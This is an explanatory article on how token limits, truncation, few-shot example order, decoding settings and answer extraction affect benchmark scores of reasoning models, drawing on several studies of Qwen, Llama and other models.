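# How token limits and prompt wording affect the measured ability of reasoning models

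## What does a single-call, zero-shot test measure?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Many published scores for language models come from a simple procedure. The tester sends the model each question once, without worked examples, and limits how much text it may produce. A program then marks whatever the model returns. A *single call* is one request and one response, with no retry, feedback or follow-up. The prompt is *zero-shot* because it contains no worked examples, unlike a *few-shot* prompt.

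A single-call, zero-shot test suits models that answer in a word or a line, but not reasoning models. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out long working before its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how such length can arise. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a model called R1-Zero problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and rewarded it for correct final answers in the required format, regardless of the working. During training, the responses grew steadily longer, and the model began to go back over its own steps. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Since accuracy rose as the responses lengthened, a test that limits the working may also limit the model's ability to solve problems.

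### From the question to the mark

A question in such a test might ask how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The answer is 400. Before giving the model the question, the tester has to decide what to write around it. The tester usually adds a *format instruction*, which specifies the form of the answer, such as a number in a box, and may also add advice on how to work. The standard prompt for SimpleBench, a test of 213 multiple-choice questions, tells the model to think step by step and to end with "Final Answer" and a letter. But according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the testers drop the step-by-step instruction for OpenAI's o-series reasoning models.

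Software next cuts the prompt into *tokens*, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes. Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token, so the question is about 18 tokens long. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. In Google's example, a sentence about a dog jumping over something, "fence" has a probability of 0.77, "ledge" 0.12 and "blanket" 0.03.

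A rule then picks one token. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most likely token. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws unlikely ones. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for each token of the response.

Greedy decoding removes random sampling from a test, but its output can still vary. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the attention backend, the low-level code for one part of the model's computation, and got different text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts, though different text need not mean a different answer. Greedy decoding can also lower a model's scores. Lambert, in the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, points out that reasoning models need a temperature above zero for their best scores, and that the model cards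 for Qwen, a family of open models from China, warn against greedy decoding in capital letters. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists temperature among the parameters that developers must leave out, so testers cannot compare GPT-6.2 Astra with an open model using greedy decoding on both.

The model then works through the problem. For the integer question, it might start with the 999 integers below 1,000, subtract the 499 even ones and the 199 multiples of 5, and add back the 99 multiples of 10, which were subtracted twice, to get 400. It may stop there, or it may check the result another way and write five times as much. The tokens it uses for this work are called *reasoning tokens*. OpenAI says the number usually ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. OpenAI does not show these tokens in its API, but it bills for them as output.

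Two settings affect how much working a model writes. *Thinking mode*, available on some models, makes the model write a long working before answering when it is on and answer directly when it is off. The provider's *effort setting* controls how long a model tends to reason. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" to "max", but each model accepts only some of the levels, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none". According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, developers can switch thinking off on Claude Opus 5 at high effort or below, but not on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1.

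An effort setting doesn't fix the number of tokens a model uses. At the same setting, a model writes less on easy questions and more on hard ones, and "high" at one company has no fixed relation to "high" at another. Anthropic used to let developers set a number of tokens for thinking alone, but Claude models from 4.7 onwards return an error if they try. On those models, testers can set a fixed limit only on the total output, which includes both the thinking and the answer.

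The *output cap* is the largest number of tokens a model may produce in one call. For OpenAI's models, it covers the hidden working as well as the visible answer. *Truncation* occurs when a response reaches the cap and the system cuts it off, and the *truncation rate* is the share of responses that end this way. The cut can fall before the first visible word, and then the user pays for the working but receives no answer. OpenAI advises developers who are starting out to leave at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together. A truncated response normally earns no mark, even if the working had already reached the correct answer.

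Suppose the model does finish and writes, "Of the 999 integers, 400 qualify." *Answer extraction* is the rule or program that picks the final answer out of that text. A rule that takes the last number extracts 400. If the model had written "400 of the 999 integers qualify", the same rule would extract 999, and the scorer would mark a correct answer wrong. After extraction, the scorer converts the answer to a standard form, so that 400 and 400.0 count as equal, and compares it with the key. Each question scores one or zero, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions.

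A single-call, zero-shot test measures only how often a particular model, with a particular prompt, decoding rule, effort setting and output cap, produced text from which a particular extractor read the right answer. Someone chose each of these things. Lambert makes the same point about larger tests, in which models use tools over many steps: "Every box is a knob someone chose, mostly undocumented." This also applies to a single call, though it involves fewer choices.

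### Why testers stopped giving examples

Before zero-shot testing became the default, testers gave the model three to eight or more solved questions before the real one. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it can do little with a bare question and needs a pattern to continue. Lambert gives the standard number of examples as five for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, and eight for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Testers often took the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability, without having it write an answer. That works badly for a reasoning model, which is supposed to work through the problem before answering.

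Then developers began training models to follow instructions, and a plain question became enough, though testers kept including examples for a while. Lambert recalls that the tests for Tülu 3, an open model from the summer of 2024, still mixed zero-shot and few-shot prompts, and that by early 2025 zero-shot was universal. In the notes to *simple-evals*, its small library of test code, OpenAI called few-shot prompts carryovers from the testing of base models and judged plain zero-shot instructions closer to realistic use.

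A single-call test is also cheap to run, because it needs only one response per question and a program to mark it. By comparison, Lambert cites a cost of more than $100,000 for a thorough run of a modern suite of agent tests. A single-call test is also easy to repeat, at least in principle, because the whole prompt is one short instruction that a tester can publish.

The best argument for zero-shot, though, is that nobody has to choose the examples, or their order. Verma ran a small experiment that shows how much the order can matter. The model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the test was 1,000 questions from MMLU with greedy decoding. Verma put the same five solved examples in front of every question and changed only their order:

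| Order of the five examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 (as in the source) | 35.8% |
| 3, 2, 1, 4, 0 | 48.0% |
| 3, 4, 0, 1, 2 | 51.0% |
| 4, 2, 3, 0, 1 | 68.9% |
| 4, 1, 3, 0, 2 | 69.8% |

The highest and lowest scores differ by 34 percentage points, though the model's knowledge of law and chemistry was the same in both cases. The lowest score, 35.8%, is not far above the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. It came from leaving the examples in their original order, as a tester who hadn't considered the order would have done.

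Verma's result doesn't show that a bad order usually lowers scores by 34 points, because the test covered only five of the 120 possible orders of five examples, once, on one small model. Greedy decoding, which Qwen's model cards warn against, may also have contributed. Verma claims only that order can matter. Even so, a tester who reports "five-shot MMLU" without the order omits a detail that could sometimes change the score by more than the difference between two models. The examples may also do little to raise scores. When Verma tested the larger Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions, it scored 77.2% with no examples and 75.2% with five.

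*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) traced part of the apparent advantage of worked examples on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, to a fault in common open-source test software that scored zero-shot answers too low. With the fault corrected, worked examples no longer improved the reasoning of recent strong models, though weaker models may still gain from them. In the strong models, the examples mainly brought answers into the format the software could read, which a clear format instruction can also do.

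### What developers advise about examples

Early advice for reasoning models went further and warned that examples could hurt performance. DeepSeek reported that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" R1's performance, and told users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format. The company didn't explain why this happens. One plausible guess is that few-shot prompts look unlike the prompts used to train R1-Zero, R1's forerunner, which contained an instruction and a question but no solved examples. DeepSeek didn't always follow its own advice, since its results table lists DROP, a reading test, with three examples.

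OpenAI gave milder advice in *Reasoning best practices*, which was written for o3 and o4-mini and is now filed under its older products. It advises developers to try zero-shot prompts first and add examples only if the output needs them. The examples should closely match the instructions, because a mismatch can worsen the results. It also says that telling these models to think step by step is unnecessary and sometimes harmful.

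Current guidance does not uniformly repeat that earlier advice. Anthropic tells developers that a few well-made examples improve accuracy and consistency, and that worked examples also help when thinking is on, because they shape how Claude approaches similar problems in its own working. Google recommends that developers *always* include examples in prompts for Gemini. In the general guide *Prompt engineering*, from the GPT-5.5 period, OpenAI presents examples as a way to steer a model towards a new task, but cautions that reasoning models may need different prompts from other models. OpenAI's prompting advice for GPT-6.2 does not mention examples.

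These recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic and Google are writing for people who build products and want a consistent tone and layout, which examples help produce. A benchmark question usually needs only a number or a letter as its answer. But Anthropic also says examples improve accuracy, and if that is right, a zero-shot score understates what a Claude model can do with a well-made prompt. The claim that examples harm reasoning models is based on DeepSeek's experience with R1, which is a poor basis for a rule about current models. A better reason to test without examples is that it makes scores easier to compare.

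### Enough room, or a stated limit

Readers may want more from a score than comparability, however. Someone who reads that a model got 70% on a mathematics test may want to know what the model can do with enough tokens, or what it does within a stated token limit. People quote the same number for both purposes, although each needs a different test.

Suppose the model needs 800 tokens to work through the integer question and check the result, but the output cap is 500. It scores zero because it is cut off before it can answer. That score is correct for a company that has to answer customers quickly and pays for every token, because the model gave no answer within the company's limits. The company should keep the cap and report it next to the score. A researcher who wants to know whether the model can count integers with a simple exclusion argument should treat the zero as a measurement error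 and raise the cap until hardly any response reaches it.

In its advice on evaluations by outside testers, OpenAI says a standardised setup may be right for comparing systems under identical conditions, but warns that it can understate a model's capability if it lacks something that model needs. OpenAI's example is GPT-5.5, which did better on long computer-security tasks when the surrounding software condensed earlier work as it went along. A single call has no such software, and its token cap may be ample for a model that reasons briefly but tight for one that checks everything twice. Lambert similarly complains that testers comparing companies' models rarely control how many tokens each one gets, even though more tokens raise the score.

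If a model answers a hard question correctly under a tight token limit, and luck is an unlikely explanation, then the model can do the question. A missing answer shows only that the model did not produce one within that limit.

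## What happens to the score when a model runs out of tokens?

The model writes its working before its answer, and both count toward the output cap, so long working can leave no room for the answer. With a cap of 512 tokens, working that takes 480 leaves 32 for the answer, which is plenty for a number, but working that needs 540 leaves none. An extractor that looks for a marked answer then finds nothing. One that takes the last number in the text may return the right answer, if the model had already found it and was checking it, but it could just as easily return an intermediate result.

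From the score alone, nobody can tell a model that can't do the questions from one that needed another 30 tokens.

### Splitting the score in two

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured how much this lowers the score. They used Qwen3-8B, the small open model that Verma also tested, because its thinking mode can be turned off, which let them compare the same model with and without thinking. They ran all 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set in both modes, with greedy decoding and the same cap on total output. Even with thinking off, the model writes a few steps in its visible answer, and the whole response averages about 150 tokens. With thinking on, the median response is 540 tokens.

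With a cap of 512 tokens, the model scored 93.1% with thinking off and 56.9% with thinking on. With a cap of 256 tokens, the scores were 87.5% and 18.0%. Turning on thinking, which should make the model better at mathematics, lowered its score by 36 percentage points at the higher cap and almost 70 at the lower one.

To see where the points went, Nie and colleagues separated the responses that finished from those that ran out of room:

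score = (share finished × accuracy when finished) + (share cut off × accuracy when cut off)

With thinking on and a limit of 512 tokens, 37.4% of the responses finished, and 99.0% of those were right. The other 62.6% reached the limit, but the extractor found the right answer in 31.8% of them, partly because it falls back on the last number in the response. The overall accuracy was therefore 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 37.0% + 19.9% = 56.9%.

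The same sum works for other models and tests, all with thinking on:

| Model and test | Cap | Finished | Right when finished | Right when cut off | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 256 | 1.4% | 100% | 16.8% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 512 | 37.4% | 99.0% | 31.8% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 1,024 | 0.2% | 100% | 17.8% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 2,048 | 17.8% | 78.7% | 36.5% | 44.0% |
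| Qwen3.5-27B, GSM8K | 512 | 0.7% | 96.3% | 17.8% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, GSM8K (200 questions) | 4,096 | 73.5% | 98.0% | 58.5% | 87.5% |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-level problems. The sum must match the observed scores because it only splits the responses into two groups and adds them back together, so the match isn't evidence for anything. The sum is useful because it shows which of the numbers is low. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B mostly didn't finish, and it rarely finished with a wrong answer.

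The model would not necessarily score 99.0% with unlimited tokens, because the responses that finish under a tight cap are mostly to easy questions, which need less working. Nie and colleagues also counted a response as finished only if it used less than 95% of the cap, so they classed some responses that stopped before the cap as unfinished. They counted 37.4% of responses as finished, but 41.3% stopped before the cap.

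The scores are also inexact. Another run with thinking on and a cap of 512 tokens gave 65.2% instead of 56.9%, and on MATH-500 a change of graphics processor could shift results by 5 to 10 points. Greedy decoding, which Qwen's developers advise against, may also have affected the scores. But when Nie and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 on 200 GSM8K questions with a 256-token cap, the model still got 62.0% with thinking off and 5.0% with it on. The gap between the two modes is far too large for run-to-run variation, hardware or greedy decoding to explain.

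### The cap at which thinking starts to pay

If thinking lowers the score under a tight token cap and raises it under a generous one, the thinking and non-thinking modes should score the same at some cap in between. The split gives a way to find this *crossover cap*.

Call the share of responses that finish F. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scores 93.1% with thinking off. Using the accuracies measured at 512 tokens, thinking draws level when

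F × 99.0 + (1 − F) × 31.8 = 93.1

Subtracting 31.8 from both sides leaves F × 67.2 = 61.3, so F is 0.912. In general:

F = (score with thinking off − accuracy when cut off) ÷ (accuracy when finished − accuracy when cut off)

About 91% of the thinking responses therefore have to finish before the model scores as well with thinking on as with it off. The crossover cap is the token limit at which that many finish. At 2,048 tokens, 92.8% of Qwen3-8B's responses finished, which puts the crossover at or a little below that limit. The observed score is consistent with this, since at that limit the model scored 93.1% with thinking on and had caught up with its score without thinking. It used 744 tokens per question with thinking on, compared with 153 with it off.

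The crossover comes at a higher token limit when the model scores higher with thinking off or when its workings are longer. On MATH-500, the model scored 54.8% with thinking and 68.4% without it at 2,048 tokens, and 71.0% with thinking and 68.6% without it at 4,096. Nie and colleagues also tested 1,187 questions from five tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. Across those tasks, thinking was 33 points behind at 256 tokens, about level at 1,024 and 11 points ahead at 2,048. Results varied considerably by task. Thinking was already ahead at 1,024 tokens on logical expressions, but still 3.7 points behind at 2,048 on questions about cause and blame.

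A tester could use this formula to avoid running a whole benchmark at every cap. Nie and colleagues drew 20 random samples of 50 GSM8K questions and used each sample to predict the scores at several caps, with an average error of about 3.5 points. But the accuracies in the formula change with the cap. On MATH-500, accuracy among the cut-off responses rose from 17.8% at 1,024 tokens to 36.5% at 2,048, presumably because the model had got further before it stopped. A prediction that held this accuracy constant missed by about 12 points. The formula is good for deciding whether a cap is anywhere near sufficient, but it shouldn't replace measuring the score.

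### Did the larger models lose more because of their size?

With a 512-token limit on GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B fell from 93.2% to 15.5%, and Qwen3.5-27B fell from 95.5% to 18.4%. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learned in training.) Each lost about 77 points, roughly twice as much as Qwen3-8B with thinking on.

The immediate reason is that the models wrote too much to finish within the token limit. Qwen3.5-9B wrote a median of 993 tokens, against 540 for Qwen3-8B, and only 0.7% of the 27B model's responses finished within 512 tokens. Scores with thinking off show that the 9B and 27B models could answer the questions. Even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the 27B model scored 87.5% with thinking on and 98.0% with it off.

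How much a model loses may depend more on its generation than on its size. Nie and colleagues attribute the differences to size, saying that larger models write longer workings and so lose more. But Qwen3.5-9B lost more than Qwen3-8B, which is only slightly smaller, and as much as a model three times its own size. The two models that lost the most both belong to the newer Qwen3.5 generation. Nie and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large as Qwen3-8B but of the same generation, on 120 GSM8K questions. Its score fell from 98.3% to 60.0%, a loss of 38 points, compared with 36 for Qwen3-8B.

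In another study, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), Qwen3-32B wrote less than Qwen3-8B on all five benchmarks with thinking on. On MATH-500, it averaged 4,376 tokens, compared with 5,251 for Qwen3-8B. This suggests that the change of generation from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 is the better explanation for the large losses, and that size may have little to do with them. The answers were also read differently. When Qwen3.5-27B ran out of room, it got 32 extra tokens to state an answer, while the extractor for Qwen3-8B searched the existing text.

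### Where the score stops rising

A model with thinking off can run out of room as well. Verma took Qwen3-8B and the same 1,319 questions, with thinking off and greedy decoding, and changed only the cap:

| Cap in tokens | Score | Responses cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
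| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Some test software inherits its token cap from tasks where the answer was one letter, so a mathematics test can end up with a cap of eight tokens by accident. A tester who didn't look at the truncation rate could then mistake the resulting score of 0.08% for the model's ability. Scores in the middle of the table, such as 51.55%, are more likely to mislead because they look believable.

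Raising the token limit above 1,024 did not improve the score. In a second sweep, Verma got 93.25% at both 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and 93.18% at 4,096. Between 1,024 and 4,096, seven of the 1,319 answers changed, one from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. But on 512 of the questions, raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 wrong answers and made no right answers wrong.

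Raising the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens also lengthened the average response only slightly, from 290.4 tokens to 293.3, because a model stops when it has finished its answer. Testers who want to measure ability therefore have little reason to set a low cap, although an occasional response will ramble until it reaches the limit.

### Same model, same questions, 36 points apart

At 256 tokens with thinking off, Verma reports 51.55% and Nie and colleagues report 87.5%. The model, the questions, the cap and greedy decoding are the same in both. The rest of the set-up is not:

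| | Verma | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score at 256 tokens | 51.55% | 87.5% |
| Responses cut off at 256 tokens | 59.2% | 11.2% |
| Average length with enough room | about 290 tokens | about 150 tokens |
| Score at 512 tokens | 92.04% | 93.1% |
| Reading of the answer | the number after a marker of four hash signs | a boxed number, a marked answer or, failing those, the last number |
| Software that ran the model | vLLM | Hugging Face Transformers |
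| Exact prompt | not published | not published |

The more forgiving extractor can explain only a little of the difference between the two scores. In the run by Nie and colleagues, 1,106 of the 1,319 responses were both finished and correct, so even with no credit for cut-off responses, their score would have been 83.9%, about 32 points above Verma's. A looser rule might have marked some of Verma's cut-off responses as correct, but the main difference between the runs is response length, which the extraction rule doesn't affect. Verma's responses were almost twice as long, so the same token cap cut off more than five times as many of them.

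It is less clear why the responses were longer. Part of the reason may be that some continued after giving the answer. Only 40.8% of Verma's responses finished within the 256-token limit, yet 51.55% were right, so at least a tenth of all responses had given a correct, marked answer and then kept going until they reached the limit. Verma noticed such continuations when inspecting the outputs. A different instruction about how to lay out the solution or a different rule for when the software stops could cause them. The choice of software could also matter. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which one reasoning model's GSM8K score varied by 16.6 points across five programs for running it. The prompt seems the most likely cause of the extra length, since an instruction to explain each step can easily double the length of a short solution, but this is a guess without the two prompts.

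Once both runs had 512 tokens, the difference between their scores shrank to about one point. Running out of tokens makes the two set-ups measure very different things, even though they measure nearly the same ability when the model has enough tokens to finish.

### Does the problem survive at realistic caps?

A cap of 256 or 512 tokens is tiny for a reasoning model. OpenAI advises starting with at least 25,000, about fifty times the larger cap. So the large losses above might occur only in cheap experiments on small models.

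Althoubi's caps were more realistic. Each question had 32,768 tokens, and the model answered it eight times at a temperature of 0.6. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 94.8% per attempt with thinking on and 84.4% with it off. Nie and colleagues had found the two modes almost equal at 4,096 tokens, which is no surprise given that the average working in Althoubi's runs was 5,251 tokens long. (The cap is not the only difference between the studies. Their scores with thinking *off* are 16 points apart as well.)

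Harder questions use up far more of the allowance. On 90 problems from AIME, the American school math contest, the average response with thinking on was 16,058 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 14,535 for Qwen3-32B. Olmo-3-Think-7B, a small open reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI, averaged 17,983. These averages are about half the 32,768-token cap, so a good number of responses could have reached it. The averages also understate how long responses would have been without the cap, because a response that reaches it is counted only up to that point.

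Still, missing answers can't have lowered the Qwen3 models' scores much. On every benchmark, in both modes, the scorer could read an answer in at least 92.87% of responses, so at most about 7% had no readable answer. The truncation rate may be different, since a cut-off response may contain a readable number and a finished one may not. The share of readable answers hardly differed between thinking on and thinking off, but thinking greatly improved results on AIME. Qwen3-8B got fewer than half of its attempts right on 79.8% of the problems with thinking off, compared with 17.0% with thinking on. At this token limit, longer reasoning raises the score much more than running out of tokens lowers it.

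Even 20,000 or 30,000 tokens are not always enough. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, gave fifteen models 2,000 short texts at a time and asked which of two labels applied to more of them, for instance whether more reviews were positive or negative. Each text was easy to label by itself. The cap was 20,000 tokens, including reasoning, and a model had up to three attempts to produce a readable answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed to produce one in 88.9% of cases and MiniMax M2.7 in 95.2%, in large part because they used up all their tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 1.1% of cases.

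The score depends heavily on how testers treat missing answers. Chen and colleagues report accuracy over readable answers only, which gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a score of 78.6%. If missing answers counted as wrong, it would score roughly 9%. The higher score covers only the unusual minority of cases in which the model finished within the token limit, while the lower one mostly reflects how often it ran out of tokens.

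Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave no readable answer in 33.7% of cases when capped at 20,000 tokens. Raising the cap to 100,000 substantially reduced the share of missing answers, but the model's accuracy still depended heavily on the order of the texts, which should make no difference to a count. So even when a tight cap has clearly lowered a score, the model may also have a problem that more tokens won't fix.

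### Giving the answer its own allowance

Besides raising the cap, another remedy is to reserve tokens for the answer so that long reasoning can't use them up. Nie and colleagues tried this on MATH-500. They first ran Qwen3-8B with thinking off and a cap of 512 tokens, and accepted the answer if the response finished, which happened on 216 of the 500 problems. They reran the other 284 with thinking on and a cap of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. If the reasoning still didn't finish, they gave the unfinished text back to the model with thinking off and allowed 256 tokens for an answer.

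Nie and colleagues measured the benefit of the separate answer step by running the same procedure without it. At 2,048 tokens, the step raised the score from 55.0% to 67.2%. At 4,096 tokens, it added only 2.2 points, from 71.8% to 74.0%, because far more workings finished without it. When the step allowed 512 tokens for the answer and a second try if no clear answer came out, the score at 4,096 tokens reached 78.8%, compared with 72.4% for the matching procedure without the step. Qwen3.5-27B, which has longer workings, gained the most. Over three samples of 200 problems at 4,096 tokens, it averaged 79.5% with the step and 45.0% without it, though Nie and colleagues reconstructed the lower figure from logs.

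Unfinished reasoning often contains enough to get the answer, but ordinary scoring ignores it. The recovery is only partial, and at 2,048 tokens the whole procedure still scored slightly below answering with thinking off, which got 68.4%. The procedure also takes up to three calls per question and feeds the model's reasoning back to it as input, so its result is not comparable with the score of a single call.

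Some providers build separate limits for reasoning and for the answer into the model's service, so one call is enough. Qwen3.6-Plus, one of the fifteen models that Chen and colleagues tested, has to answer when it reaches its reasoning limit, and it always gave a readable answer. Its accuracy was 75.2%, about the same as the 75.5% that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored on its readable answers. But if missing answers count as wrong, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B drops to about 50%. Because these are different models, the separate limits may not explain the whole 25-point gap, but they clearly explain why Qwen3.6-Plus had no missing answers.

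### When an unfinished working is worse than none

Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) report in *Broken Chains* that a model can score lower with unfinished reasoning than with none. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on competition mathematics. They first measured how many tokens each model used without a limit, then limited it to 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number. At the 50% limit, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% when it reasoned in the usual way and 53% when the prompt told it to give the answer directly. At the 30% limit, the scores were 7% and 47%. At the 10% limit, Gemini 3 Flash scored 17% with reasoning and 67% without.

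Su and colleagues conclude that unfinished reasoning misleads the model. On their account, the model has set up quantities it never worked out and premises it never used, so when it has to answer from there, it produces an ending that doesn't follow from the reasoning. This may be right, but their experiment doesn't establish it, because they describe no separate step in which the model has to answer from the unfinished reasoning. If a response stops before the answer, it scores zero however sound its reasoning was, and the low scores are then evidence only that answers were missing.

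The results are also hard to interpret. Each way of answering had its own limit, set as a share of its own normal length, so "50%" was not the same number of tokens with and without written working. The paper presents them in charts, without a table of counts, and its descriptions don't agree. In one place, Su and colleagues write that direct answers scored higher than cut-off working at the 10% limit for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. In another, they write that both models scored 0% at that limit. They introduce three benchmarks, but an appendix describes the token-limited runs as using AIME problems. The quoted percentages all match whole numbers out of 30, the number of problems in one year's AIME. If the test had 30 problems, 53% against 17% means 16 correct answers against 5, which is a large difference but from a very small test.

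Nie and colleagues have cleaner evidence for the same idea, though only for Qwen3-8B. On GSM8K, they stopped the model after 256 tokens of thinking, then gave it another 256 tokens to answer with thinking off. This time it had enough room, since it normally needs about 150 tokens to answer. It scored 67.6%, compared with 87.0% when it saw only the question and had the same 256 tokens to answer. The unfinished working made it worse at questions it could otherwise do, perhaps because it tried to continue from the step where it was cut off instead of starting again.

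Answering from unfinished reasoning works better on harder questions, where the reasoning is longer. On MATH-500 with a 4,096-token limit, the procedure that did this scored 5.4 points higher than direct answering. Part of that gain came from reasoning that finished within the limit, but the model also answered about half of the 157 unfinished cases correctly, possibly because a few thousand tokens may already contain most of the solution, whereas a few hundred may be only preamble that gets in the way.

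Models also differ in how much a token limit lowers their scores. In tests by Su and colleagues, Grok 4.1 kept 83% of its score with a tenth of its usual tokens, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored close to zero at that limit when they wrote out their reasoning. Grok may normally write far more than the problems require, or the limit may not have covered all of its hidden reasoning. Su and colleagues do not identify the cause.

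## Can the token limit decide which model comes first?

Suppose two invented models take the same test. Model A gets 80% of the questions it finishes right, and Model B gets 95%. Model A is brief, so it finishes 95% of its responses within 1,000 tokens and all of them within 8,000. Model B writes much more and finishes 60% within 1,000 tokens and 98% within 8,000. If the scorer marks unfinished answers wrong, each score is the share finished multiplied by the accuracy when finished:

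| | Cap of 1,000 tokens | Cap of 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 × 80% = 76% | 1.00 × 80% = 80% |
| Model B | 0.60 × 95% = 57% | 0.98 × 95% = 93.1% |

Model A leads by 19 points at the small cap and Model B leads by 13 at the large one, though neither model has changed. Once A finishes all its responses, B ties with A when B finishes about 84% of its own (80 ÷ 95). A tester who sets the cap below that point puts A first, perhaps without realizing that the cap decided the order.

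Real cases are messier because accuracies change with the cap, as the split of Qwen3-8B's scores showed. The arithmetic proves only that a swap in ranking is possible. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models swap places at the caps people use.

### Four models at seven caps

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, looked for such swaps among four open models: Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, Qwen3-32B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The Qwen and OpenAI models are reasoning models, while the Llamas write only the steps they are prompted for. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Every model answered all 2,017 questions at seven caps, doubling from 64 to 4,096 tokens, for a total of 56,476 responses. Decoding was greedy, the prompt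 did not include the cap, and unfinished responses counted as wrong.

| Benchmark | Cap | First | Second | Their scores | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 20B | 62.4% to 48.6% | 59.57 |
| GSM8K | 512 | GPT-OSS 20B | Llama 3.3 70B | 79.2% to 76.6% | 2.78 |
| GSM8K | 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen3-32B | 92.3% to 80.2% | 86.12 |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen3-32B | 94.9% to 91.7% | 15.86 |
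| MATH-500 | 256 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3% to 13.5% | 16.41 |
| MATH-500 | 512 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 20B | 49.4% to 30.0% | 70.51 |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 20B | 63.3% to 48.2% | 43.81 |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B | Llama 3.3 70B | 70.8% to 67.1% | 2.54 |
| GPQA | 256 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 7.1% to 4.5% | 1.07 |
| GPQA | 512 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2% to 13.6% | 4.56 |
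| GPQA | 1,024 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 20B | 40.9% to 27.8% | 9.47 |
| GPQA | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B | Llama 3.3 70B | 51.0% to 50.0% | 0.02 |

The leading model changes with the token limit on every benchmark, and models below first place move even further in the rankings. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B came last with 7.7% at a limit of 256 tokens but scored 91.5% at 4,096, 14 percentage points ahead of the Llama model that led at 256.

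### Which of these leads are real?

The last column of the table comes from McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same questions. It ignores the questions that both got right and those that both got wrong, because they don't help to separate the models. That leaves the questions that exactly one model got right. Between equally good models, these should split about evenly, like coin tosses. If b questions went to one model alone and c to the other alone, then

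χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Two equally good models will produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty.

On GPQA at 512 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B got 42 questions right and Llama 3.3 70B got 27. The published χ² of 4.56 implies that 29 questions were answered correctly only by the small model and 14 only by the large one, since (15 − 1)² ÷ 43 = 4.56. A split that uneven seldom happens by chance. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS got 101 right and Llama 3.3 70B got 99, so they were practically tied.

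Evidence of a reversal requires a clear lead for each model, at different token limits. GSM8K meets this test, since Llama 3.3 70B was 14 points ahead of GPT-OSS at 256 tokens and about 15 behind at 1,024. On MATH-500, Llama 3.3 70B led clearly up to 1,024 tokens, but chance could easily explain GPT-OSS's lead at 4,096 (p = 0.11). On GPQA, the two Llamas changed places between 512 and 1,024 tokens, but the small model's lead has a p-value of about 0.03, and one result of that strength among a dozen tests isn't surprising. On both MATH-500 and GPQA, only one side of the reversal has a p-value below 0.01, so Guedes de Souza and Panisson's claim that rankings reverse on all three benchmarks at that level is too strong.

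The early GPQA leads are also weak evidence of scientific knowledge. At 512 tokens, the top model scored 21.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Llama 3.1 8B was ahead because it reached an answer more often.

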